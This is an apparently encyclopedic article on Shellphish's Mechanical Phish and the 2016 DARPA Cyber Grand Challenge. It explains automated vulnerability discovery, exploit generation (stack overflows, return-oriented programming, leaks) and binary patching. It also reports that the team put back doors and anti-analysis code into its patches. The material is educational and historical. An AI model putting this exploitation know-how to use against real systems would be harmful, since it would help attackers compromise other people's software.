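# Mechanical Phish: Shellphish's autonomous hacking system at the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

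## The contest and Shellphish's entry, 2014 to 2015

Mechanical Phish is a program that finds security flaws in other programs, writes attacks that use those flaws, and repairs them, all without human help. Shellphish, a hacking team centred on the University of California, Santa Barbara, built it for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between such programs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, ran the contest from 2014 to 2016 and called such machines cyber reasoning systems. Seven of them played in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, and Mechanical Phish came third, winning $750,000.

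A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An exploit is an input that takes advantage of the mistake, or a small program that sends that input. A patch is a change that removes the mistake or makes it harmless. The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge had only binaries, the compiled programs that a processor runs, and not the source code.

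*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the team's account of its system in a professional magazine, gives a textbook example of a vulnerability. A function asks for a visitor's name and copies it into a 20-byte space without checking its length. The space is on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its local variables. Just past it is the return address, the location where the processor continues when the function ends. A 24-letter name overwrites the return address, so the processor jumps to a meaningless location and the program crashes. A sender who chooses the last four bytes carefully can turn this crash into an exploit by making the processor jump to a location of the sender's choice.

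Shellphish looked for such flaws with two techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Bianchi (2015), in *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, explained them with a toy program that prints a winning message if the user types a number from 10 to 99. Fuzzing runs a program on many varied inputs and watches for a crash or new behaviour. Trying 1, then 2, and so on produces the message at 10, but trial and error would be hopeless if the only winning number were 123456789012. Symbolic execution runs the program on an unknown, x, instead of a fixed number. At each branch the analysis splits and records the condition for going each way, here x ≥ 10 and then x < 100, and a solver computes a number that meets all the conditions on the chosen path. The solver can find a twelve-digit number without much difficulty, but every further branch can double the number of paths, so a large program soon has too many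 to follow.

### A game for machines

DARPA based the contest's format on capture-the-flag, a game played by human hackers. In the attack-and-defence version, each team looks after a networked computer, and all the computers run the same flawed services. Each team studies its own copy of the services, fixes what flaws it can, and uses what it learns to break into the other teams' computers. A team proves each break-in by giving the organisers a flag, a piece of secret data taken from the other team's computer. DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosts one of the best-known of these games every year.

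DARPA's *CGC*, its page on the programme, calls the hunt for software flaws "effectively artisanal": professionals search millions of lines of code, repairs usually take months, and attackers have the upper hand in the meantime. DARPA hoped that machines that could find and fix a flaw within seconds might one day reverse this. It also wanted a lasting research community and a public record of automated systems competing in real time.

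*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the longest of the team's accounts, describes a further purpose of excluding people from the contest. Without human help, the entrants had to write algorithms for what a skilled hacker does by intuition, in both attack and defence. Nobody expected the resulting systems to work on everyday software straight away. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest with DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. They wrote that the 2016 machines would have struggled with real-world programs about as much as those cars would have struggled in a city.

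The contest ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA made for it. Programs make system calls to the operating system to do things like read a file or send a message. Symbolic execution does not actually run these calls, so its developers have to write a model of each one. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE has only seven, which end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and supply random bytes. DECREE also has no file storage. Team Shellphish reported that many of its members thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

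DECREE was also easier to attack. Bianchi listed two standard protections that it lacked. One stops the processor from running data on the stack as code, and the other randomizes the addresses of a program's parts each time it starts. Without them, an overflow like the one in the name example leads more directly to control of the machine than on an ordinary computer.

The programs themselves were less artificial: they were built with an ordinary compiler and ran on 32-bit x86, a long-established family of PC processors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* describes each one as a network service that performed a job such as file transfer or peer-to-peer networking over a custom protocol and had at least one memory-corruption flaw that an attacker could trigger from the network. A challenge was one such program, or sometimes several binaries working together.

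### The rules of the final

DARPA's final ran for 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. Up to 30 challenges were in play at a time, and each stayed for at least ten rounds. Every team began with identical copies of the challenges. In human games the players attack each other directly, but here each machine submitted its exploits to the organisers, who ran them against the opponents' copies from the next round on. Machines also submitted patched binaries to the organisers. After a machine submitted one, its copy of that challenge was out of service for the whole of the next round, and the patched version took over in the round after that.

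During the round of downtime, all opponents could download the patched binary and, in principle, study it and adapt their exploits. DARPA wanted to discourage patches that merely rearranged the program in the hope that nobody would examine it.

An exploit took the form of a "proof of vulnerability", a small program that talked to the target and had to succeed in one of two ways:

- **Type 1** proved control over execution. The target had to crash with chosen values in its instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and in one other register, a storage slot inside the processor. The proof and the organisers' system agreed on the values beforehand, and the proof had to control at least 20 bits of each, so an accidental crash had roughly one chance in a trillion of passing.
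- **Type 2** proved a leak. The proof had to read four consecutive bytes from a 4,096-byte area of the target's memory that the operating system had filled with random data. This area played the part of the flag, and the target did not have to crash at all.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, the scoring designers' own article, call the scoring algorithm the key driving force behind any capture-the-flag competition. For each challenge in each round, a team received

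score = availability × security × evaluation

and its total was the sum over all challenges and rounds. Availability ran from 0 to 100. It was the lower of two marks, one for how well the patched program still did its job and one for how little time and memory the patch cost. Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose to 2 with the share of opponents that the team's own exploit defeated.

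If a team's program works perfectly, no opponent exploits it, and the team successfully attacks two of its six opponents, the evaluation factor is 1 + 2/6, or about 1.33, and the program's score is 100 × 2 × 1.33, or about 267. The score would be 200 if the team attacked no opponents and 400 if it successfully attacked all six. If one opponent exploited the program, any of these scores would be halved, but exploits by the other five would not lower it further.

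Patching initially lost a team points under this formula, because availability fell to zero for the round of downtime. A team that patched a program nobody was attacking lost 200 points that round. It regained 100 points in each later round in which the patch stopped an exploit, so it broke even only if the patch blocked attacks in two rounds before the challenge left the game.

Teams also had to guess at part of the scoring formula. They knew that a patch could add 20% to a program's file size and 5% each to its running time and memory use without penalty, but DARPA kept secret how the score fell beyond those limits so that nobody could tune a machine to the formula. Even the overall equation was hard to find. In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll describes searching the rules and FAQs without success before finding it in a small graphic in the event brochure. The live broadcast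 had shown two contradictory versions.

### Shellphish and the qualifier of June 2015

Giovanni Vigna, a professor at Santa Barbara, founded Shellphish to play the DEF CON game with his graduate students. Team Shellphish dates the founding to 2005, while Bianchi dates it to 2004. By the time of the Cyber Grand Challenge, its members had spread to other universities and countries, but most of those who worked on the contest came from the Santa Barbara security laboratory.

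DARPA paid a few teams in advance on the strength of their proposals and let anyone else enter at their own expense through an open track. The laboratory was too busy with other research to apply for the money. Some of its students later joined the open track, about ten minutes before registration closed according to the blurb for their DEF CON talk, *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2016). They did not start work until two and a half weeks before the qualifier. Their prototype combined an existing fuzzer with the symbolic execution of angr, the laboratory's framework for analysing binaries. By Team Shellphish's own description, the prototype crashed more often than the programs it was meant to crash.

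The qualifier began at noon Eastern time on 3 June 2015 and lasted 24 hours. More than 100 teams had registered for the contest, but Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that organised the DEF CON game in those years, counted only 28 that took part. Each received the same 131 programs. Teams could watch their machines and restart them if they failed, but could not use anything they learned about the programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that Shellphish's system crashed 42 of the programs and protected 49 against crashing. (Bianchi's slides from August 2015 list 44 crashes instead of 42.) The result earned Shellphish one of the seven places in the final and $750,000, which paid for the development of Mechanical Phish.

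In the qualifier, each machine worked alone on DARPA's programs, with no opponents and so no flags to steal. The rules counted any input that caused an invalid memory access as an exploit, which let teams put off the hard problem of turning crashes into working attacks. The qualifier's test of patches was stricter than the final's, because a patched program could not crash on any of the organisers' test inputs. In the final, it could still crash if the crash was of no use to an attacker.

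Defence also dominated the scoring. A team's other points for each program were multiplied by a number between zero and one that measured how well it had protected that program. A team that crashed a program but failed to patch it therefore got nothing, while doing both earned twice as much as patching alone. The score then fell if the patched program lost function or speed.

Shellphish had two patching tools for these rules. Fidget, which the team had written for human contests the summer before DARPA announced the challenge, needed no knowledge of the flaw. It enlarged each function's part of the stack and put unused space between the variables. In the name example, an overlong name would run into this padding and never reach the return address. Fidget inserted thousands of bytes in some places, on the theory that no attacker sends hundreds more bytes than a crash requires. It was hard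 to tell where one variable ended and the next began, because the compiled program no longer records this. If Fidget split a single variable in two, the program broke, so the tool had a safe mode that padded only the gap between the variables and the return address.

CGrex ran the program on an input known to crash it, found the instruction at fault, and worked out how that instruction computed the memory address it was about to use. It then inserted code to compute the same address first and check whether the program had any memory there. If there was none, the inserted code ended the program with an orderly exit, which did not count as a crash. CGrex repeated this until none of the known inputs crashed the program.

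DECREE has no system call for checking whether memory is in use, so the code in Shellphish's *CGrex* uses other system calls to find out. If a call is given a bad address, the operating system refuses to read or write there and returns an error code. *CGrex* passes the suspect address to the call that supplies random bytes to test for writing, or to the call that waits for data to test for reading, and checks for the error.

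Neither tool fixed the underlying flaw. Fidget moved the target out of reach, and a program patched with CGrex still stopped working when attacked. Both succeeded because the organisers tested every patch against a fixed set of inputs prepared for the original program, and no opponent could adapt to the patched version. Team Shellphish found that at least one other qualifying team had earned defence points by simply replacing each crashing instruction with a call to exit. Shellphish used neither tool in the final, though it dropped Fidget only at the last minute, because of a bug it had no time to fix.

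The company Trail of Bits finished ninth and did not qualify, although its machine was much better than Shellphish's by the obvious measures. According to the company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the machine found flaws in 65 programs and successfully patched 94, nearly twice as many as Shellphish protected.

Trail of Bits' patched programs ran too slowly. Its system translated each binary into a compiler's intermediate language, added a check to every memory access it could not prove safe, and translated the result back. The company preferred this method to checking only the accesses near a known bug because it also stopped flaws the system had never found. But the translation itself produced slow programs, and the company came last for performance among the top ten teams.

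Trail of Bits had estimated its score at 106, good enough for second place, but the official score was 21.36. The company had not expected the gap because DARPA kept the official measuring tools secret and the company's own tools gave different results. In its own tests, even the worst of its patching methods had a median overhead of 33% in processor time and 69% in memory. Memory looked like the problem, so the engineers reduced memory use by using more processor time. DARPA measured the overhead at 76% for processor time and 28% for memory. DARPA had run two scored rehearsals, in December 2014 and April 2015, at which teams could have compared their measurements with the official ones, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after the second.

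## Finding flaws and writing exploits: the system built by 2016

For the final, Shellphish replaced its prototype with a system of about 100,000 lines of code, mostly in Python. About 70,000 of those lines were angr, which most of the other parts depended on. Mechanical Phish, which contained no language model, found flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs and solving equations. It wrote exploits by working through a list of methods the team had programmed in advance.

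DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores, 16 terabytes of memory and 64 terabytes of disk space. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Shellphish had a dozen people working on its system. The team had more than a year between the qualifier and the final but left most of the work to the last three months, so the whole system took about three person-years. They believed that the companies in the contest had smaller teams that could work on it for the full two years. Team Shellphish also admitted that it joined the components together only at the last minute, which caused performance problems that it had not fully solved by the day of the final.

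### One program's path through the machine

When a new challenge appeared, a component called Ambassador downloaded it from DARPA's game server and saved it in a database called Farnsworth. The database held everything the components needed to share, such as binaries, crashing inputs, exploits and patches. Components communicated only through the database, reading their instructions from it and writing their results back.

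Meister, the scheduler, then selected jobs to run on the challenge. For each type of analysis, a small program checked the state of the game and proposed jobs, each with a priority. Meister started the highest-priority jobs first and continued until the servers had no processor time or memory to spare. If a higher-priority job arrived later, Meister stopped a lower-priority one to make room. For example, an attempt to build an exploit from an unreliable crash had low priority, and jobs for a challenge that had left the game had none.

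Components called workers ran the jobs, which included fuzzing, writing exploits, making patches and testing the results. Scriba compared the finished exploits and patches and chose what to submit and when, and Ambassador sent the files to DARPA. Network Dude recorded the game's network traffic, which contained both normal sessions with the programs and other teams' attacks. Either could give the fuzzer a good starting point.

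The team expected the final to last about ten hours, during which nobody could repair anything, so it made almost every component stateless, meaning that the component kept nothing important in its own memory. If Meister crashed, for example, the jobs it had started carried on, and a new copy of Meister could get the state of the game from Farnsworth. Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many servers, restarted failed components automatically, on a different server if necessary.

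Farnsworth itself could not be stateless, so the team ran five copies of the database on five servers. If the main copy failed, a monitoring program would make one of the others the main copy and create a replacement. Components that lost their connection in the meantime would retry at increasing intervals. In the team's tests, Mechanical Phish kept exploiting and patching programs with up to two-thirds of the servers down.

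DARPA let the finalists' machines play against its real game server only in practice sessions, which began without warning and lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds. The sessions were long enough to check that the parts worked together but too short to expose faults that took hours to develop. One session started while the team was moving its database, so members launched the components by hand and kept the database on a sheet of paper.

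### angr

Researchers had published many techniques for analysing binaries before the contest, but often as prototypes that nobody else could run. In *(State of) The Art of War*, Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2016) present angr as a remedy, with common building blocks for recreating these techniques and comparing them fairly. They recreated one published system for generating exploits in a weekend.

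angr first translates a binary into VEX, an intermediate language that works for several families of processor. It then steps through the translated code and keeps track of what each register and memory location would contain. It stores a known value as a number and an unknown value as a formula. If the program adds 5 to an unknown x, angr stores x + 5. To solve the conditions it collects at branches, angr relies on an existing program called Z3.

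Shellphish made angr open source soon after the qualifier, and people installed it about 6,000 times in the first three months. It is still available on the angr website in 2026 and now also works as a decompiler, a tool that turns a binary back into readable source code.

### Driller: finding the crashes

Mechanical Phish looked for flaws with Driller, which combined fuzzing with angr's symbolic execution. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) explains the combination by dividing a program's input into two kinds. General input, such as a person's name, can take many valid values. Specific input, such as a password or the name of a command, must match one of a few values. Checks on specific input split a program into what the paper calls compartments. Fuzzing is good at exploring the code inside a compartment, while the solver used in symbolic execution is good at getting past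 the check that leads to the next one.

The fuzzer was American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular free tool that all seven finalists used. AFL changes an input at random, runs the program on it, and records which jumps the program makes from one block of code to another. If an input causes a jump that AFL has not recorded before, AFL keeps that input and changes it further. AFL also keeps an input that makes a loop run a very different number of times. It groups the counts as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a loop that can run a thousand times adds only about ten inputs.

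Team Shellphish changed the emulator that AFL used to run programs so that DECREE's system call for random bytes always returned the same bytes. A given input then always had the same effect. Every run of a program was also identical until it first asked for input, so AFL could start each test from that point instead of from the beginning. The team also made the emulator stop any program that tried twice to read past the end of its input, because some programs would otherwise loop forever.

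AFL eventually reaches a check that random changes are very unlikely to pass. If it makes a set number of changes without finding a new jump, Driller treats it as stuck and hands the inputs it has kept to angr, which works as follows:

1. angr runs the program symbolically on one of the kept inputs, with every byte temporarily fixed at its actual value. Only one direction is possible at each branch, so angr follows the same path that AFL did.
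2. At each branch, it checks whether the other direction would lead to a jump that AFL has never recorded.
3. If so, angr releases the fixed bytes but keeps the conditions that the program has placed on the input so far. The solver then looks for an input that meets those conditions and goes the other way.
4. angr explores a short distance beyond the new jump, in case the check has a second part, and passes the new inputs to AFL, which starts changing them in turn.

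Stephens and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that reads 100 characters and a number. An attacker can reach its flaw only if exactly 25 of the characters are the letter B and the number equals a specific 32-bit value. Symbolic execution on its own splits in two at every character, which makes up to 2<sup>100</sup> paths. AFL can find an input with 25 Bs, because it detects when the number of Bs changes, but it has about one chance in four billion of guessing the number. In Driller, AFL finds an input with 25 Bs, and angr follows the path that input takes and solves for the number.

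Driller limits path explosion by having angr follow one path for each input that AFL has kept. AFL keeps few enough inputs for angr to trace them in the time available.

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the 131 programs from the qualifier, leaving out five that consisted of several binaries. They gave each program up to 24 hours, the same as in the contest.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
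|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

The qualifier's top-scoring team had also crashed 77 programs, while Shellphish's prototype had crashed 42. Stephens and colleagues caution that the comparison with the top team is only indicative, because they had more time to prepare than that team did and could refine Driller as they went.

AFL found most of the crashes. It got stuck on 41 programs, and angr could produce useful new inputs for only 13 of them. Nine of those 13 then crashed. Symbolic execution alone had already crashed three of the nine, so only AFL and angr together could crash the other six.

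In the 13 programs where angr helped, it helped a lot. AFL's first attempt found only 28% of the jumps that Driller eventually found in them. angr found another 15% itself, and AFL found the remaining 57% by working from angr's inputs.

One of the six programs tests designs for electrical circuits. AFL got stuck almost at once, after reaching 58 blocks of code, because the program required the number 13,980 or 809,110 to select a mode. angr solved for both numbers. AFL soon got stuck at another check. After angr solved that one too, AFL reached 271 more blocks. On its third turn, angr found the codes for adding particular circuit breakers to the design. AFL then changed the breakers' details until the program crashed, about two and a quarter hours after the start.

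Driller worked badly on some kinds of program. Suppose a program requires a command to come with a hash (a short code computed from the command's text) and later checks the command itself one piece at a time. Almost any random change to the command or the hash makes the two disagree, so AFL is useless there and Driller has to rely on slow symbolic execution. Driller could also miss commands when a program used the same code to check for every command. The jumps inside that code are the same for each one, so after solving for one command Driller might not try the others.

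Eißfeldt (2016), in *'Driller' tool uses AFL*, told AFL's mailing list about the Driller paper. AFL's author, Michal Zalewski, called the approach viable and the DARPA programs "probably a legit benchmark", but he thought that finding new bugs in real software that others had already fuzzed thoroughly would be stronger evidence.

### From a crash to an exploit

A crash alone scored points in the qualifier but not in the final. The published methods for automatically turning crashes into exploits were weak. In the angr paper, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that their versions of these methods produced exploits for only four of the same 126 programs.

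They illustrate the difficulty with a program that decodes a text by taking a different branch for each character and writing a fixed value to memory. A long text overflows the available space, which should let an attacker choose what is written past the end. But the path that led to the crash allows only one possible character at each position, so the solver cannot change any of them. It would need a different path through the decoder, and the existing methods had no way to search for one.

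Mechanical Phish used three tools to produce exploits. None of them had to identify the programmer's mistake. Two started from a crash and looked for the registers and memory that the input controlled at that moment.

PovFuzzer was the simpler of these two. It ran the program repeatedly, changing one byte of the crashing input at a time, to see which bytes affected the instruction pointer and which affected another register. It could then set those bytes to the required values to prove control. If the program had crashed while reading from an address taken from the input, PovFuzzer changed the address to that of the secret data and checked whether the program printed any of it. The method failed if the program first did much arithmetic on the input, such as multiplying parts of it. But it was fast and did not depend on angr, which Team Shellphish conceded "might still have occasional bugs".

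Rex was slower but more powerful. It used angr to follow the crashing input through the program, recording a formula for every register and memory location. At the crash, it added further conditions that described a successful exploit and used the solver to find an input that met them all.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues show how this works on the function that copies a visitor's name into a 20-byte space. AFL easily finds a name that is too long and crashes the program. Call the bytes of the input s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub> and so on. The first 20 bytes, s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>19</sub>, fill the space, and the next four, s<sub>20</sub> to s<sub>23</sub>, overwrite the return address. Rex's trace shows that the instruction pointer at the crash equals those last four bytes, so Rex adds two conditions:

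- s<sub>0</sub> … s<sub>19</sub> = a short piece of machine code chosen by the attacker
- s<sub>20</sub> … s<sub>23</sub> = the memory address where that code begins

The solver's answer is the exploit. When the function ends, the processor jumps to the start of the "name" and runs it as code, which DECREE allows. The answer must also satisfy every condition on the path to the crash. If the program had accepted only letters in names, there might have been no solution, and Rex would have tried something else.

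Rex had several such techniques, depending on what the input controlled:

- **The instruction pointer.** If the input also controlled a second register, Rex only had to solve for the values that the organisers required. Otherwise it could run its own code, as in the example. Some opponents' patches might prevent this, so Rex could also chain together fragments of code already in the program, a method called return-oriented programming.
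- **An address the program reads from.** Rex pointed the address at the secret data, in the hope that the program would print it. Alternatively, it pointed the address at other data from the input, so that the program carried on past the first crash and perhaps reached a more useful one.
- **An address the program writes to, and the value it writes.** Rex looked for something worth overwriting, such as a return address.

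An exploit could not be a fixed sequence of bytes, because it and the organisers agreed on the required values only when it ran. Some programs also required answers to random puzzles. Team Shellphish gives the example of a program that prints "Solve the equation: 6329*4291" and waits for the answer, 27157739. During fuzzing the numbers were always the same, so AFL or angr could find an answer that worked every time, but in the real game they changed. Rex therefore looked for conditions that linked the input to random data the program had already printed. It put those conditions into the exploit with a small solver, Boolector, which worked out the right reply while the exploit ran. Z3, another solver, was too big to include.

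The third tool, Colorguard, dealt with flaws that cause no crash. For example, a program might read past the end of a piece of text and print whatever comes next, including secret data. Searching the output for the secret bytes was unreliable because the challenge authors often had the program scramble them before printing.

Colorguard instead ran the program in angr with a fixed input and treated only the secret data as unknown. This was relatively fast, because angr needed its slow symbolic mode only for code that touched the secret. The run produced a formula for everything the program printed. If the formula involved four consecutive secret bytes, the solver checked whether they could be worked out from the output. If they could, Colorguard wrote an exploit to do that.

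Many programs also used the secret area as a source of random numbers, which could make the formulas enormous. Colorguard therefore ignored any expression that contained more than 13 secret bytes. The limit was arbitrary, but the team chose it because it was fast and still caught every leak in their examples. Even with this limit, Colorguard was too slow to run on every input AFL tried, so it examined only the inputs AFL kept and missed any leak that appeared only in the discarded ones.

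Shoshitaishvili and colleagues attributed some of the system's missed exploits to programming errors, but they also concluded that automatic exploitation needs more than a "bag of techniques". A human expert often uses other functions of a program first, to arrange its memory so that triggering the flaw does something useful. Mechanical Phish could not go back and add such steps before the flaw. It relied on AFL happening to produce a crash with the memory already arranged, although AFL selected inputs for the new code they reached, not for their value to an attacker. Rex could sometimes get from a poor crash to a better one, but only by continuing forward from the point where the program had failed.

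## Patching, and the final of 4 August 2016

Patcherex, the part of Mechanical Phish that made patches, added general defences to almost every program to make flaws harder to exploit, rather than repairing the flaws themselves. It added the same defences whether or not the system had found a crash. Shellphish had planned to write patches for particular flaws too, but had too few people to finish the work. The team also feared that patching the same program repeatedly would cause too much downtime.

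### General defences

One defence protected the return address, which the visitor's overlong name overwrote in the earlier example. The added code combined this address with a random number when a function started and again just before it ended. It used XOR, an operation that restores the original value when repeated with the same number. If an attacker overwrote the address without knowing the random number, the processor would jump to an unpredictable place, and the program would still crash, but not in a way the attacker controlled.

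To save running time, Patcherex skipped functions that used no stack buffer. It also skipped any function that more than five others called, on the assumption that it was a standard utility and unlikely to contain a bug. The defence could not stop one variable from overflowing into its neighbour. Fidget might have disrupted such attacks, but the team had dropped it.

To prevent leaks, Patcherex also added a check to the system call for sending data, which stopped the program from sending any four consecutive bytes of the secret area. The check kept a record of the latest bytes sent, so leaking them one at a time did not work either. It would presumably have missed a secret that the program scrambled before sending, a kind of leak that Colorguard could find.

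Opponents could download every patched binary, so Patcherex also added code to hinder analysis. Some of this code slowed down symbolic execution, and some was bait, such as an apparent leak that would lead an opponent's tools to write a useless exploit. One addition triggered a bug that Shellphish had discovered in QEMU, a popular emulator (software that imitates a processor), and made it hang. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that this froze DARPA's display system during the final, while it was showing an attack on one of Shellphish's patched programs.

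Shellphish hid a back door in its patches as well, so it could break into any team that copied one. Price and colleagues learned that several teams had done this, but nobody copied a back-doored patch. They also found no team that had exploited a flaw accidentally introduced by a rival's patch. Shellphish thought it too dangerous to run its heavier analysis on rivals' patched binaries and knew of no team that did so.

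### Putting new code into a binary

Instructions in a compiled program refer to each other by address. If a patch inserts ten bytes in the middle, everything after them moves, and the references have to change too.

The simpler of Patcherex's two methods left the original code where it was. It overwrote an instruction with a jump to new code elsewhere in the file. The new code carried out the overwritten instruction and the added ones, then jumped back. This method rarely broke a program, but it made the program bigger and slower.

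The main method, which the team later published as Ramblr, turned the whole binary back into assembly language, a readable form of machine code in which labels can stand for addresses. Patcherex made its changes there, and an ordinary assembler worked out the new addresses. The hard part is recognising the old addresses, because a compiled program stores addresses and ordinary numbers in the same way. If Ramblr mistook a price for an address, the patched program would calculate with the wrong price. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that Ramblr cannot guarantee that it will avoid such mistakes. It worked on almost all of the contest's programs, which were small and self-contained, but the researchers did not expect it to do well on large ones.

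Reassembly also let Patcherex delete code. DARPA had compiled most of the challenges without optimisation, so the programs did a lot of needless work, such as copying values that never changed. Patcherex removed some of this work to offset the time its defences added. Team Shellphish reports that the patched programs often ran as fast as the originals.

Shellphish also made an easy saving by removing a PDF file that every challenge contained, along with the code that read through it at startup. The team supposed that DARPA had put them there to test the teams' tools. According to Price and colleagues, the organisers added them as padding because some challenges were so small that a single extra page of memory could have reduced their availability to zero.

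The padding weakened one of DARPA's aims. The organisers had penalised extra memory and processor time to encourage small repairs to specific flaws, and did not think general hardening would advance the field. But teams could offset the overhead of general hardening by removing the padding.

Patcherex made up to three versions of each program: one with detours, one reassembled, and one reassembled and optimised. Mechanical Phish submitted the optimised version if it could, because that version was the fastest, although it was also the most likely to be broken. During the final, the system checked only that the program did not crash on a few short inputs, such as the letter B or some blank lines. In the team's earlier trials, fewer than 2% of patches had broken a program or slowed it too much, so more testing seemed unnecessary.

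### When a patch pays

Under the scoring formula, a team loses 200 points for a round of downtime and 100 for a round in which it is exploited. If opponents would exploit an unpatched program in K rounds, counting from the round of downtime, a perfect patch improves the team's score only if K is greater than 2. If the team is also attacking with the same program, both losses grow by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change.

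An imperfect patch has to prevent more. If it reduces availability to a fraction a for the m rounds after the downtime, it pays only if

K > 2 + 2m(1 − a)

A patch that costs 5% of availability for 20 rounds, for example, has to prevent more than four exploited rounds instead of two.

Nobody could know K in advance. When opponents exploit only a share p of the programs, patching every program is worthwhile if p × K is greater than 2, where K is now the average for the exploited programs. Shellphish guessed that p would be about 70%, because the qualifier's machines had crashed about that share of the programs and its own system was exploiting a similar share of DARPA's practice programs. At 70%, a perfect patch is worthwhile if attacks last three rounds or more. Price and colleagues report the official count, in which the seven machines exploited only 20 of the final's 82 programs, or 24%.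 At that rate, attacks have to last more than eight rounds for a perfect patch to be worthwhile.

The team had considered patching a program only once an opponent exploited it, but could not reliably detect this from the game's data. It had also considered waiting until Mechanical Phish had used its own exploit against the program, since other machines could probably find or copy the same exploit. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that, a few hours before the final, the team chose to patch everything, encouraged by how well its patches seemed to work. Mechanical Phish would patch each program in its second round, or one round later if an exploit was ready to go first. If the patched program then performed poorly in DARPA's measurements, the system would restore the original and never patch that program again.

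Mayhem, the machine that won, was more selective. It belonged to ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Alex Rebert, the team's captain, told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that Mayhem looked for signs that an attack was likely, such as finding a bug within seconds, which meant other machines would probably find it too. Mayhem also sent opponents inputs that caused harmless crashes, in the hope that they would waste a round on a patch. Brumley (2018) adds in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem could combine general hardening with a patch for a specific crash. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless an attack seemed likely.

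### The result

The final began at 9 a.m. in Las Vegas and lasted a little over nine hours. Lunge Technology's archive page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, counts 96 rounds; the usual figure of 95 seems to leave out round 0.

The table combines Team Shellphish's counts with the availability ranking from *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), slides by a member of the Xandra team. A program-round is one program in one round.

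| Machine | Points | Programs it exploited | Flags captured | Programs on which it lost flags | Program-rounds in which it lost flags | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 | 160 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 | 61 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 | 68 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 | 87 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 | 104 | 6 |
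| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 | 189 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 | 127 | 7 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs, captured the most flags and lost flags on the fewest programs, but ranked only fifth for availability. Mayhem came first overall despite ranking sixth in both attack and defence.

Xandra, built by the University of Virginia and GrammaTech, lost flags on two more programs than Mechanical Phish but in seven fewer program-rounds. It too relied partly on general hardening. Davidson describes a defence that marked where functions could validly return and ended the program if a function was about to return anywhere else. He reports that an opponent got past Xandra's defences on only one program, in one round. If so, nearly all of its 61 losses must have been on programs it had not yet patched. Team Shellphish guessed that Xandra could tell when it was under attack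 and patched only then.

In the Xandra team's own article, Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues rank their machine first for security, second for availability and fourth for attack. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* calls Xandra's offence average but says that when it found an exploit, it did so very quickly. Consistent with this, Xandra captured about 53 flags for each program it exploited, twice as many as Mechanical Phish.

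Third place, and its $750,000 prize, remained uncertain for three days. According to DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), a second system for checking the scores accepted several exploits that had failed in the game, which put the order of third and fourth place in doubt. This happened because the checking system had tested some exploits against the wrong programs. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mechanical Phish's third place on 7 August.

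### Failures during the final

Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but wrote exploits for only 15. Team Shellphish traced part of the gap to a one-line check, accidentally left in PovFuzzer, that made it reject every challenge made of several binaries. Only PovFuzzer could write exploits for those challenges. The team blamed the rest of the gap on scheduling problems that it never identified. Kubernetes also started jobs too slowly to use all of the servers' capacity.

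Another bug stopped the analysis of network traffic after 15 rounds. The component responsible tried to download the complete traffic recording every minute, and the recording soon became too large. Because of a separate bug, the components that chose and submitted patches sometimes had different round numbers, so Mechanical Phish submitted different patches for the same program in successive rounds and incurred downtime each time.

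Mechanical Phish patched 78 of the 82 programs and later withdrew 17 of the patches (22%, compared with less than 2% in the trials). Ten of these had broken the program and seven had made it too slow. The system made 107 submissions, including repeats. It lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone.

Mechanical Phish did worst after it patched one program in round 39. The measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply, and it withdrew those patches too. In fuzyll's table of scores by round, it earned 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points in rounds 40 to 42. An entrant that did nothing would have earned 2,900 in each round, or about 4,900 more in total.

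Team Shellphish attributed this to the scoring system, in which one program's performance seemed to affect the scores of others. Price and colleagues explain the same kind of event differently. Their unnamed "Team B", almost certainly Shellphish, patched all but three programs, whether or not anyone was attacking them, and reverted to the original if performance was poor. Shellphish's own count leaves four programs unpatched. One of Team B's programs used so much processor time that it slowed down others on the same computer, and the team's system then withdrew patches that had nothing wrong with them. On this account, DARPA had measured a real slowdown that the team itself had caused.

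The team had a better case about the measurements at the start of each challenge. Every machine was running the same unpatched program at that point, so all seven should have had the same availability. Mechanical Phish averaged 98.24%, the lowest of the seven. Xandra averaged 99.73%, and Jima had the highest average, 99.85%. Team Shellphish points out that this difference could have changed the rank of every team except the winner.

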